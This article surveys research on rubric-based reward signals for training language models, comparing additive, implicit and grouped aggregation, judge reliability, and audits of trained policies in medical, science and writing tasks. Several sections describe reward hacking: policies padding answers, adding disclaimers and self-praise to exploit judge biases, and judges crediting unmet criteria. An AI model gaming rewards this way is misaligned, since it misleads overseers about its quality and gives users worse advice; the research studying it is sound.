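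OpenRS scored lower, at 82.3%, on the benchmark closest to ordinary human preference, a set of Chinese-language votes from Chatbot Arena. It also returned "Same" on 20.1% of those pairs. Since the two figures add up to more than 100%, the accuracy calculation must have excluded some ties or given them partial credit, which makes OpenRS harder to compare with reward models that always choose a winner. None of the four benchmarks measures agreement with professionals such as physicians or lawyers.

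### OpenRS as a training reward

To save time, OpenRS picks one answer at random as an anchor and compares the others only with it. A group of 16 answers then takes 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 it would take to compare every pair. Each answer's reward is its score against the anchor, plus or minus points for automatic checks such as word limits.

This saves a lot of computing, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the judge writes different criteria for each pair. One answer may earn +1 against the anchor for its accuracy and another +1 for its tone, and the training algorithm treats the two answers as equally good.

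Jia and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter policy for 149 steps with each of three rewards. The policy averaged 68.4 on five public benchmarks with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with a version of OpenRS that scored answers one at a time, and 71.3 with the full pairwise version. Most of the improvement came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, it fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The gain is encouraging, but it is narrow and comes from a single policy.

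The share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30% at the start of training to 45% by step 70. Answers from one model resemble each other, so even a good judge will often find little difference between them.

### Seeing how the judge weighed the criteria

The main objection to implicit aggregation is that nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria. This is true of *Rubrics as Rewards*. If answer A gets a 3, an auditor can read the rubric and the rating but has no record of how the judge got from one to the other. The low rating might reflect the missing hospital advice or the answer's style.

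One of Gunjal and colleagues' own experiments strengthens the objection. When they removed the importance weights from the rubrics and kept implicit aggregation, the policy scored 37.6% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the weights. The wording may have already indicated to the judge which criteria mattered, or the weights may never have affected its verdicts. Either way, a physician who marks emergency care as "essential" can't assume that the label has any effect.

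The numbers on the scale can also affect the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels and left their descriptions unchanged. A judge that followed only the descriptions would have reached the same verdicts, but the scores shifted by more than the judges' ordinary randomness could explain. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, was affected most on three of the benchmarks.

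An auditor can still test how much a criterion counts for a given answer by editing the answer and asking for a new rating. For example, the auditor could add a sentence to answer A that sends the family to hospital. If the rating jumps from 3 to 9, and removing the advice about fluids leaves the rating unchanged, the judge is behaving much as the physician would. The auditor would have to repeat this for many answers, because implicit aggregation is meant to let the weights change from case to case.

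OpenRS offers a more direct solution, since it records every criterion, weight and verdict, and anyone can redo the sum. However, the judge sees both answers before it writes the criteria, so it could pick a winner first and then choose criteria that favor that answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The record doesn't show why the judge chose its criteria.

### Overall scores, separate criteria and human agreement

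Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, give a reason for caution about having the judge tick off every criterion before giving its rating. They compared human ratings with those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put every pair of answers in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

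One of their tasks was to judge how well AI-written texts followed instructions. Three expert annotators had given each text an overall score from 1 to 5 and had also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Huynh and colleagues compared the judges' overall scores with the experts' overall scores, and the judges' checklist results with the experts' checklist results:

| What the judge was asked for | GPT-4o | Llama |
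|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, after three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checklist, all questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |

When the judges answered all the questions at once, they returned "yes" far too often. A checklist completed this way could therefore be a poor record of the answer's merits, even though it would look transparent. Asking about each criterion separately is much more reliable, but it takes as many judge calls as additive aggregation.

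The overall score did better here, but this isn't a direct test of implicit aggregation, because the judge gave that score on a general five-point scale without seeing the checklist. Results on student essays were mixed. For the essay task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with human raters better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score, even when it rated all five at once. Llama did better with the overall score. On the two simpler essay tasks, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with human raters as well as or better than its scores on most of the separate criteria. Splitting a judgment into parts seems to help some judge models when they would otherwise have too much to consider at once.

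Huynh and colleagues also measured how closely a rater's overall scores followed the same rater's checklist results. On the instruction task, tau was 0.534 for the experts, 0.640 for GPT-4o when asked one question at a time, and 0.531 for Llama. On the essays, both models' overall and criterion scores agreed more closely than the human ones did, but the human overall and criterion scores came from different people.

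So GPT-4o's overall verdict seems to add less to its checklist than an expert's does. This matters for any hybrid that relies on a model's holistic judgment, because a verdict that mostly repeats the checklist can't make up for what the checklist omits.

### What the written criteria leave out

Some researchers try to make judges justify their scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, which scores text using a judge model with no further training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), RULERS fixes the criteria in advance, so that they can't shift from one answer to the next, and requires the judge to cite evidence for each scoring decision. A final step adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores. For answer A, an auditor could check whether the judge had found any sentence that tells the family to go to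 hospital. The quotation would confirm that the judge had looked for the right thing, but not how much it counted toward the score.

Even a judge that follows the rubric exactly can disagree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judge models with human raters who used the same written criteria. The models agreed most closely with the raters where a level's description referred to something visible in the text. Where its meaning depended on an unwritten convention, the scores of every model except the Decider differed from the raters' in the same direction every time, and the Decider's did so in four of seven cases. For example, the raters of one set of essays by English learners may have judged each essay against what learners usually write, a standard the rubric didn't explain.

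The study couldn't separate this cause from others, such as a general reluctance among models to award top marks. But averaging the verdicts of several judge models, a common remedy, wouldn't remove an error of this kind that they all share. Scored examples are a more promising way to convey such conventions. When Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o three sample essays and some background, and had it rate each criterion separately, its agreement with human raters on word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554.

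## Using one signal to audit the other

Developers can also train a model with either the rubric or the holistic judgment and use the other to check the result. The checking signal can be slow and expensive because it only has to judge a few hundred answers. In a detailed audit of this kind in 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on rubric rewards and then had judge models compare the answers without seeing the rubrics.

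### Verifier failure and rubric limitations

A bad answer can get a high rubric score because the judge model, or "verifier", credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure. The judge may also apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, which they call a rubric-design limitation. Suppose an answer about the child who is hard to wake says only to "seek help if things get worse". If the judge ticks "sends the family to emergency care", that is verifier failure. The invented drug dose exposes a rubric-design limitation, because no criterion covers it and even a perfect verifier wouldn't penalize it.

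Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. Each subject had one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers for evaluation, not for training.

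To isolate verifier failure, they gave the panel the same answers and rubrics as the training judge. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they calculated an exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_{k} w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums run over all evaluation prompts. If the judge newly credits the emergency criterion (weight 1.0) and the fluids criterion (weight 0.3), and the panel rejects only the emergency criterion, the rate is 1.0/1.3, or 77%.

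With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected most of the newly credited criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%.

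GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the kinds of error occurred in similar proportions. Both judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, inferred things the answer never stated, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent some errors of the first kind, but a better judge evidently makes fewer errors of all three kinds.

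Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect verifier failure without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much the probability of those answers under the policy fell when the rubric was removed. This "self-internalization gap" shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores rose almost to the end. The gap is an easily measured signal for when to stop training, but it measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself is any good.

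### Judging the answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where verifier failure was least common. The panel compared the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the base model (the same model before training). When the panel had the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model when it had the rubrics and the base model when it didn't.

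The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

For each of the main changes, all three models' ratings moved in the same direction. A better training judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

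These judges saw no rubric for the question, but they had written instructions that named the five dimensions, described points on each scale, and required them to count false claims. Under these instructions, an answer that listed many items and got several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained model's answers were long and contained more false claims, so this rule may have shifted some verdicts toward the base model. A judge asked only which answer was better might have preferred the base model less often.

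### Criteria that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, disclaimer or style feature, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalize faults such as false statements, made up 8.6%. All five criteria in the sick child example are presence-based. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could mislead.

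During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a line about consulting a doctor to almost any answer, so disclaimers are an easy way to earn reward. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

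To see whether these changes went together, the researchers followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints. When the policy met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, and a judge told to count false claims would mark it down for that. The additional false claims are still a fault in medical advice, since a patient could act on any one of them.

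Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not reweight the criteria or add penalties and then retrain, and they ran each configuration only once. Their explanation fits the results on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, but the HealthBench prompts also differed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduced the reversal in medicine and offers a rival explanation, that adding up the criteria causes much of the problem.

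### How far to trust the panel

No physician compared the trained and base models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, but only one criterion at a time. On about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. This is similar to the agreement between human raters on similar tasks. The result supports using the panel to grade answers against rubrics, although the answers and rubrics in this check came from elsewhere. It doesn't show that physicians would share the panel's overall preference for the base model.

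The same check complicates the results on verifier failure. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 against the medical experts, slightly above GPT-5.4 and just below the other two panel members. So when the panel unanimously rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits, the panel may sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored clearly lower, at 76.3, so the conclusion that it was exploited is safer.

A rubric-free verdict can also depend heavily on which model gives it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compare rubric-trained policies with their untrained versions. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. In science, however, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so an audit using only one of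 them would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicted. The medical result is more reliable because judges from several companies agree on it, but it still needs to be checked against a sample of physicians' verdicts.

### Using a rubric to inspect holistic rewards

The roles can be reversed. If people's overall preferences drive the training, a developer may want to know what those preferences reward, and a list of written traits can help to find out. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a tool for this. For each preference pair, a language model decides which answer shows more of a given trait, such as verbosity or confidence, and the tool then compares its choices with the human ones:

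$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose one answer is clearly more verbose in 80 of 100 pairs, and people prefer the more verbose answer in 52 of those 80. Relevance is then 0.80. Agreement is 65%, against 50% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.30. The strength is relevance times kappa, 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24.

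In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, voters most favored structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11). This may help explain why reward models overvalue length and formatting. In another dataset, verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 for expert annotators, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. So a model used in place of an expert may put more weight on length than the expert would.

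The tool can also compare two models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Compared with the public release, the arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm, where 1 is the maximum. *PRISM-X* (2026) similarly scores conversations from models fine-tuned on people's preferences for several traits, and estimates how far the fine-tuning shifted each trait and the length of the answers.

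In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use written criteria to check whether a model can learn the right things from preference data. Their system trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A judge model scores answers from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including reasoning, factual grounding and completeness. The "demand" for a factor is the average score of successful answers on a benchmark minus the average score of unsuccessful ones. The "supply" includes how often the two answers in a preference pair differ on that factor.

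For Qwen3-4B, sound reasoning distinguished successful answers from failed ones on five of seven benchmarks. But in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the two answers differed in reasoning in only 14.6% of pairs, compared with 47.4% for completeness. In Tulu3, another dataset, they differed in reasoning in about 41% of pairs. A developer who wants a model that reasons better could use these figures to see, before training, that most HelpSteer3 labels provide little information about reasoning. The benchmark results are only associations, however, and successful answers may score well on a factor that did not contribute to their success.

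### What a list of criteria misses

This kind of audit can detect only the traits on its list. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their list is necessarily incomplete and provide a way to search for new traits. They also stress that a trait's high strength doesn't prove that people wanted it. For example, voters might prefer long answers because those contain more of what they asked for.

Some of what people value may be hard to put on any list. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much by studying 2.8 million texts that people had rated, selected or rejected in real life. For each of 42 tasks, they used several automated methods to discover criteria that predict the human choices, and had language models score the texts on those criteria. They then trained one model on the scores alone and another on both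 the scores and the texts. Any improvement in the second model's predictions comes from something the criteria didn't capture.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

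$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = 0.57$$

Written criteria captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in creative writing, humor and academic peer review. When two annotators examined texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often noted clear writing, a twist or novelty. The annotators could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

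Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gaps. They estimated the value of criteria that their search had missed, tried better prompts and larger judges, and removed misleading cues such as the time of posting. The gaps remained, although the researchers don't claim to have proved that tacit knowledge causes them. The study did not cover medical advice, and what counts as articulable depends on which model reads the criteria. Still, the results suggest that a rubric audit would miss less in law than in fiction. Written criteria also explained expert selections, such as prizes, better than popular votes, which is encouraging for audits of expert judgment.

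Criteria can miss qualities that change which text wins. When the two models picked different academic papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. Spangher and colleagues also found that emphasizing written criteria more in a preference model made it lose more of the preference that the criteria didn't express. If a developer responded to a rubric audit by training on its criteria, the policy could improve on every listed trait but lose some of what made people like its answers.

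### Feeding the audit back into training

Training on an audit's results also damages the audit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Every auditor has some bias. If training doesn't reward answers for appealing to that bias, a rise in the auditor's score is reasonable evidence that quality has improved. Once the auditor's score is part of the reward, the policy can raise it by increasing either $r_{\text{true}}$ or $B$, and the score doesn't show which one increased. Suppose an auditor gives two extra points to answers that praise themselves. A self-praising answer of quality 5 gets a 7 and beats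 an answer of quality 6 that doesn't praise itself. Training on these scores would make self-praise more common, and the auditor's scores would rise even if quality didn't.

An auditor that shares the training judge's biases is unreliable even if it is kept out of training. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise to a reward for following instructions. The resulting policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suggest that answers that exploit the reward may happen to suit the model that judges Arena-Hard.

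A judge that is kept out of training and has different grading habits can be a very informative check on the training judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The researchers kept Claude out of training because it cost 20 times as much. If Claude had supplied the reward, its score would probably have kept rising too, and would not have revealed the problem. Using the audit to decide which checkpoint to keep also makes it somewhat less independent, but choosing among 30 checkpoints exploits the auditor's biases far less than hundreds of training steps would.

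*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric as a gate in training. The reward itself has no criteria. It is a single score that measures how confidently the model predicts a reference answer after its own reasoning. The system discards all the sampled answers to a prompt if there is a criterion that none of them meets, or if the highest-rewarded answers meet too few criteria. On a task of revising scientific paragraphs, the gate raised the policy's win rate against the untrained model from 57.8% to 61.6%. Adding the rubric scores to the reward instead gave worse results, and the policy sometimes stopped revising the paragraphs at all.

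A yes-or-no gate gives the policy less to exploit than a graded reward, but the policy still adapts to it, and the gate rejected fewer groups as training went on. The policy also met more criteria on new prompts, so it had learned something general. However, the model's starting version wrote those criteria and judged the answers, so neither result is an independent check on quality.

In RubricOpt, the policy reviews its own failures after each round and proposes edits to the rubric's wording, which automatic checks accept or reject. In the tested round, the system added seven words that tightened the criterion on factual grounding. The preference labels stay fixed, but the rubric appears in the prompt during part of the training, so it is used for training as well as inspection.

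Chen and colleagues tested the edit by continuing training from the same point with and without it. The edited rubric led to a higher score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation (6.83 against 6.42 out of 10), and very slightly lower scores on three other benchmarks. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the failures that prompted the edit came from the questions they used to evaluate it. The MT-Bench gain could therefore reflect a better rubric or one adjusted to those questions. Both models also scored below the 6.93 that the policy had reached before this extra round of training.

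Using separate questions for diagnosis and final testing would have avoided this problem, but even fresh questions protect only against the failures they cover. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found this limit when it tested automatic checks on revised rubrics. A check based on labelled examples could detect only the kinds of damage in those examples. Other checks each guarded against one fault, either rejecting too many good reports or overlooking problems. Only a combination protected against both in nearly every case.

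## Clinical advice: the same criteria summed, grouped or judged whole

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that their trained model gave worse answers because the rubrics rarely penalized faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. It tests this by keeping the medical criteria word for word and changing only how a judge model's verdicts become a reward. It also proposes a method called ProRubric (short for "protocol-level rubrics"), which sorts criteria into a few groups and gives credit only for complete groups.

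They trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps each on medical questions from RubricHub, and repeated every main run three times. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, supplied the rewards.

### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers report two scores for each medical policy. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each individual question, which resemble the checklists used in training. Most published work reports only this score. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These criteria concern whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

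DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Physicians set the standard for appropriateness but did not apply it to these answers. The researchers checked the model's grading against about 61,000 physician labels on other answers. Its agreement with them was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On the criteria for complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician.

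These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive aggregation | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

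Every reward raised coverage, but all four trained policies gave less appropriate advice than the model they started from. A developer who measured only coverage would have missed this decline. Additive aggregation cut appropriateness by more than half, a loss of 28.1 points. ProRubric did best, but it recovered only 10.8 of those points.

The full text of one test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The policy trained with additive aggregation replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

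### Compensation between criteria

Under additive aggregation, each criterion an answer meets adds a fixed amount to the reward, however bad the rest of the answer is. A policy that misses the critical decision can therefore make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria, which the researchers call compensation. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $W$ is the total weight, its expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / W$, which always rises with $p_i$ at the rate $w_i/W$. A reminder to drink fluids is easy for a language model to add, while a correct decision about emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, so the policy gains more reward sooner by adding reminders.

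Conjunctive grouping changes these rates. A group $g$ with total weight $W_g$ earns that weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent of each other, the chance of this is the product of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{g} \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{i \in g} p_i$$

The benefit of improving on one criterion then depends on the others in its group:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

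In the example of the child who is hard to wake, giving the follow-up advice 10 percentage points more often adds 0.010 to the expected reward under additive aggregation. If the advice is instead grouped with the cause and the fluids, for a combined weight of 1.3 out of 3.0, the same improvement adds only 0.004 when the policy meets each of the other two criteria 30% of the time. It adds 0.035 when the policy meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards an improvement on one criterion much more when the policy already meets the others most of the time.

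Here is the whole example with two groups:

| Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care, duration | 1.7 | unmet | met |
| Cause, fluids, follow-up | 1.3 | met | unmet |
| **Score** | 3.0 | 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

Answer A falls from 0.67 to 0.43 because its question about duration no longer counts without the referral. Answer B stays at 0.57, so the order reverses and matches the physician's.

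This depends on the judgment of whoever grouped the criteria, though. If the duration question had gone into the second group, A would have kept its 0.67 and B would have dropped to 0.33, a worse result than the plain sum gave. Grouping only stops criteria from compensating for each other within a group, because points from different groups still add up.

### Failure clauses

In ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro forms the groups once, before training. It divides each checklist into two to five dimensions that follow the phases of a consultation, and rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the dimension unmet whatever else the answer contains. The training judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per dimension. ProRubric is therefore a hybrid that takes a weighted sum of a few small holistic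 judgments. An auditor can see from the verdicts which phase of the consultation went wrong, but not which criterion was responsible.

In ProRubric's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric grouped them into four weighted dimensions: emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that got everything right except the emergency would still score 174/233, or 0.75. The emergency dimension can also be too strict. It fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink, so an answer that sent the patient straight to hospital without that advice would earn none of the 59 points.

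Some of these incentives are visible without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped | Implicit | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
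| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about one point, so the smallest changes here may be noise. Additive aggregation clearly rewarded name-dropping, and grouping stopped that. The failure clauses probably explain why ProRubric penalized the needless test more than plain grouping did. But none of the rewards fell much when the key recommendation was removed, a failure that grouping is supposed to prevent. Perhaps the untrained model's answers rarely completed the relevant group even before the removal, so they had little credit to lose.

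### Length, weights and the KL penalty

Additive training made answers almost four times as long. To test whether the added length was lowering appropriateness, the researchers halved the maximum length and retrained. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

Changing the weights did not help either. In one run, the researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed all credit for formatting and duplicate items, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, so giving emergency care more weight in the sick child example would probably not be enough in training.

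A KL penalty, another common safeguard, lowers the reward as the policy's behavior moves away from the untrained model's. Under additive aggregation, small penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. A large penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned very little. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, a somewhat better compromise. Under the largest penalty, ProRubric led by 4.3 points, less than the minimum of five that the researchers had predicted before the experiment.

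All of these rewards compare least favourably with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate ready-made answers. RubricHub includes a set of such answers, each the best of six samples by rubric score. A model trained on them scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and scored about the same as ProRubric for coverage. The researchers conclude that the data did not cause the collapse. They also describe ProRubric's remaining loss as part of a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the rubrics require. But the fine-tuned model improved on both measures, which suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. It lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.

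### How much the grouping adds

Implicit aggregation needs no groups, rewriting or failure clauses, and in medicine it did as well as ProRubric. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, it scored 47.6 for appropriateness, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8 and well above additive aggregation's 29.5. When GPT-5.6-luna replaced DeepSeek as the grader of the smaller policies' answers, plain grouping scored 22.4, implicit aggregation 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3. Additive aggregation was again far behind at 14.4, and the untrained model again scored highest by a wide margin, at 33.7.

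Strictness doesn't seem to be essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version. None of the successful rewards had the judge score criteria in isolation and add up the scores.

Grading can be too strict for training. When the researchers merged everything into a single all-or-nothing dimension, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a holistic judgment to get a training signal from them. When all eight answers to a question tie, a judge model compares them in pairs, and a preference counts only if it stays the same when the order of the two answers is reversed. In a single run, this raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the benchmark,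 from 36.4 to 39.0.

It is still unclear whether ProRubric's policy is better overall than the untrained model. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the ProRubric policy in about two thirds of the medical pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. A sample of physicians' choices would be the natural way to settle this.

A second team, at the South Korean company NAVER, has since compared additive and implicit aggregation in medicine (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). After 200 training steps, the model trained with additive aggregation had the higher raw score on HealthBench-Hard, 56.2 against 50.5. Its answers were also about twice as long, and adjusting for length reversed the order, to 3.8 against 31.9. The team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once extra material no longer improves the answer in the judge's view, whereas a sum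 keeps rising with each additional criterion met. They chose implicit aggregation for their own model. The result supports the claim that sums encourage padding, although a length adjustment is a much cruder measure than the physicians' criteria, and the team trained most of its configurations only once.

### Science, dialogue and writing

Outside medicine there were no physician criteria, so the ProRubric researchers had DeepSeek apply four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids needless material. Additive training lowered the resulting score by 7.1 points in dialogue and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In dialogue, implicit aggregation and plain grouping recovered most of the loss. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

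The science rubrics may explain the difference. Their criteria ask for substantial work, such as deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't satisfy just by mentioning the topic, so grouping has little of that behavior to discourage. The researchers suggest that long lists of these criteria also overload the judge, and that rewriting them as a few coherent dimensions makes judging easier. Rewriting each criterion separately did not help, so the improvement seems to need both the grouping and the new wording. The researchers don't know why additive training improved writing.

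Grouping criteria works less well when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and additive aggregation scored 62.9, because ProRubric's policy tended to summarize the main approaches and skip some of the rarer ones.

### Gates and dependencies

A developer can also make the whole reward depend on the essential criteria instead of forming groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. If emergency care is the only essential item, answer A scores 0 and B keeps its 0.57, however the other criteria are arranged.

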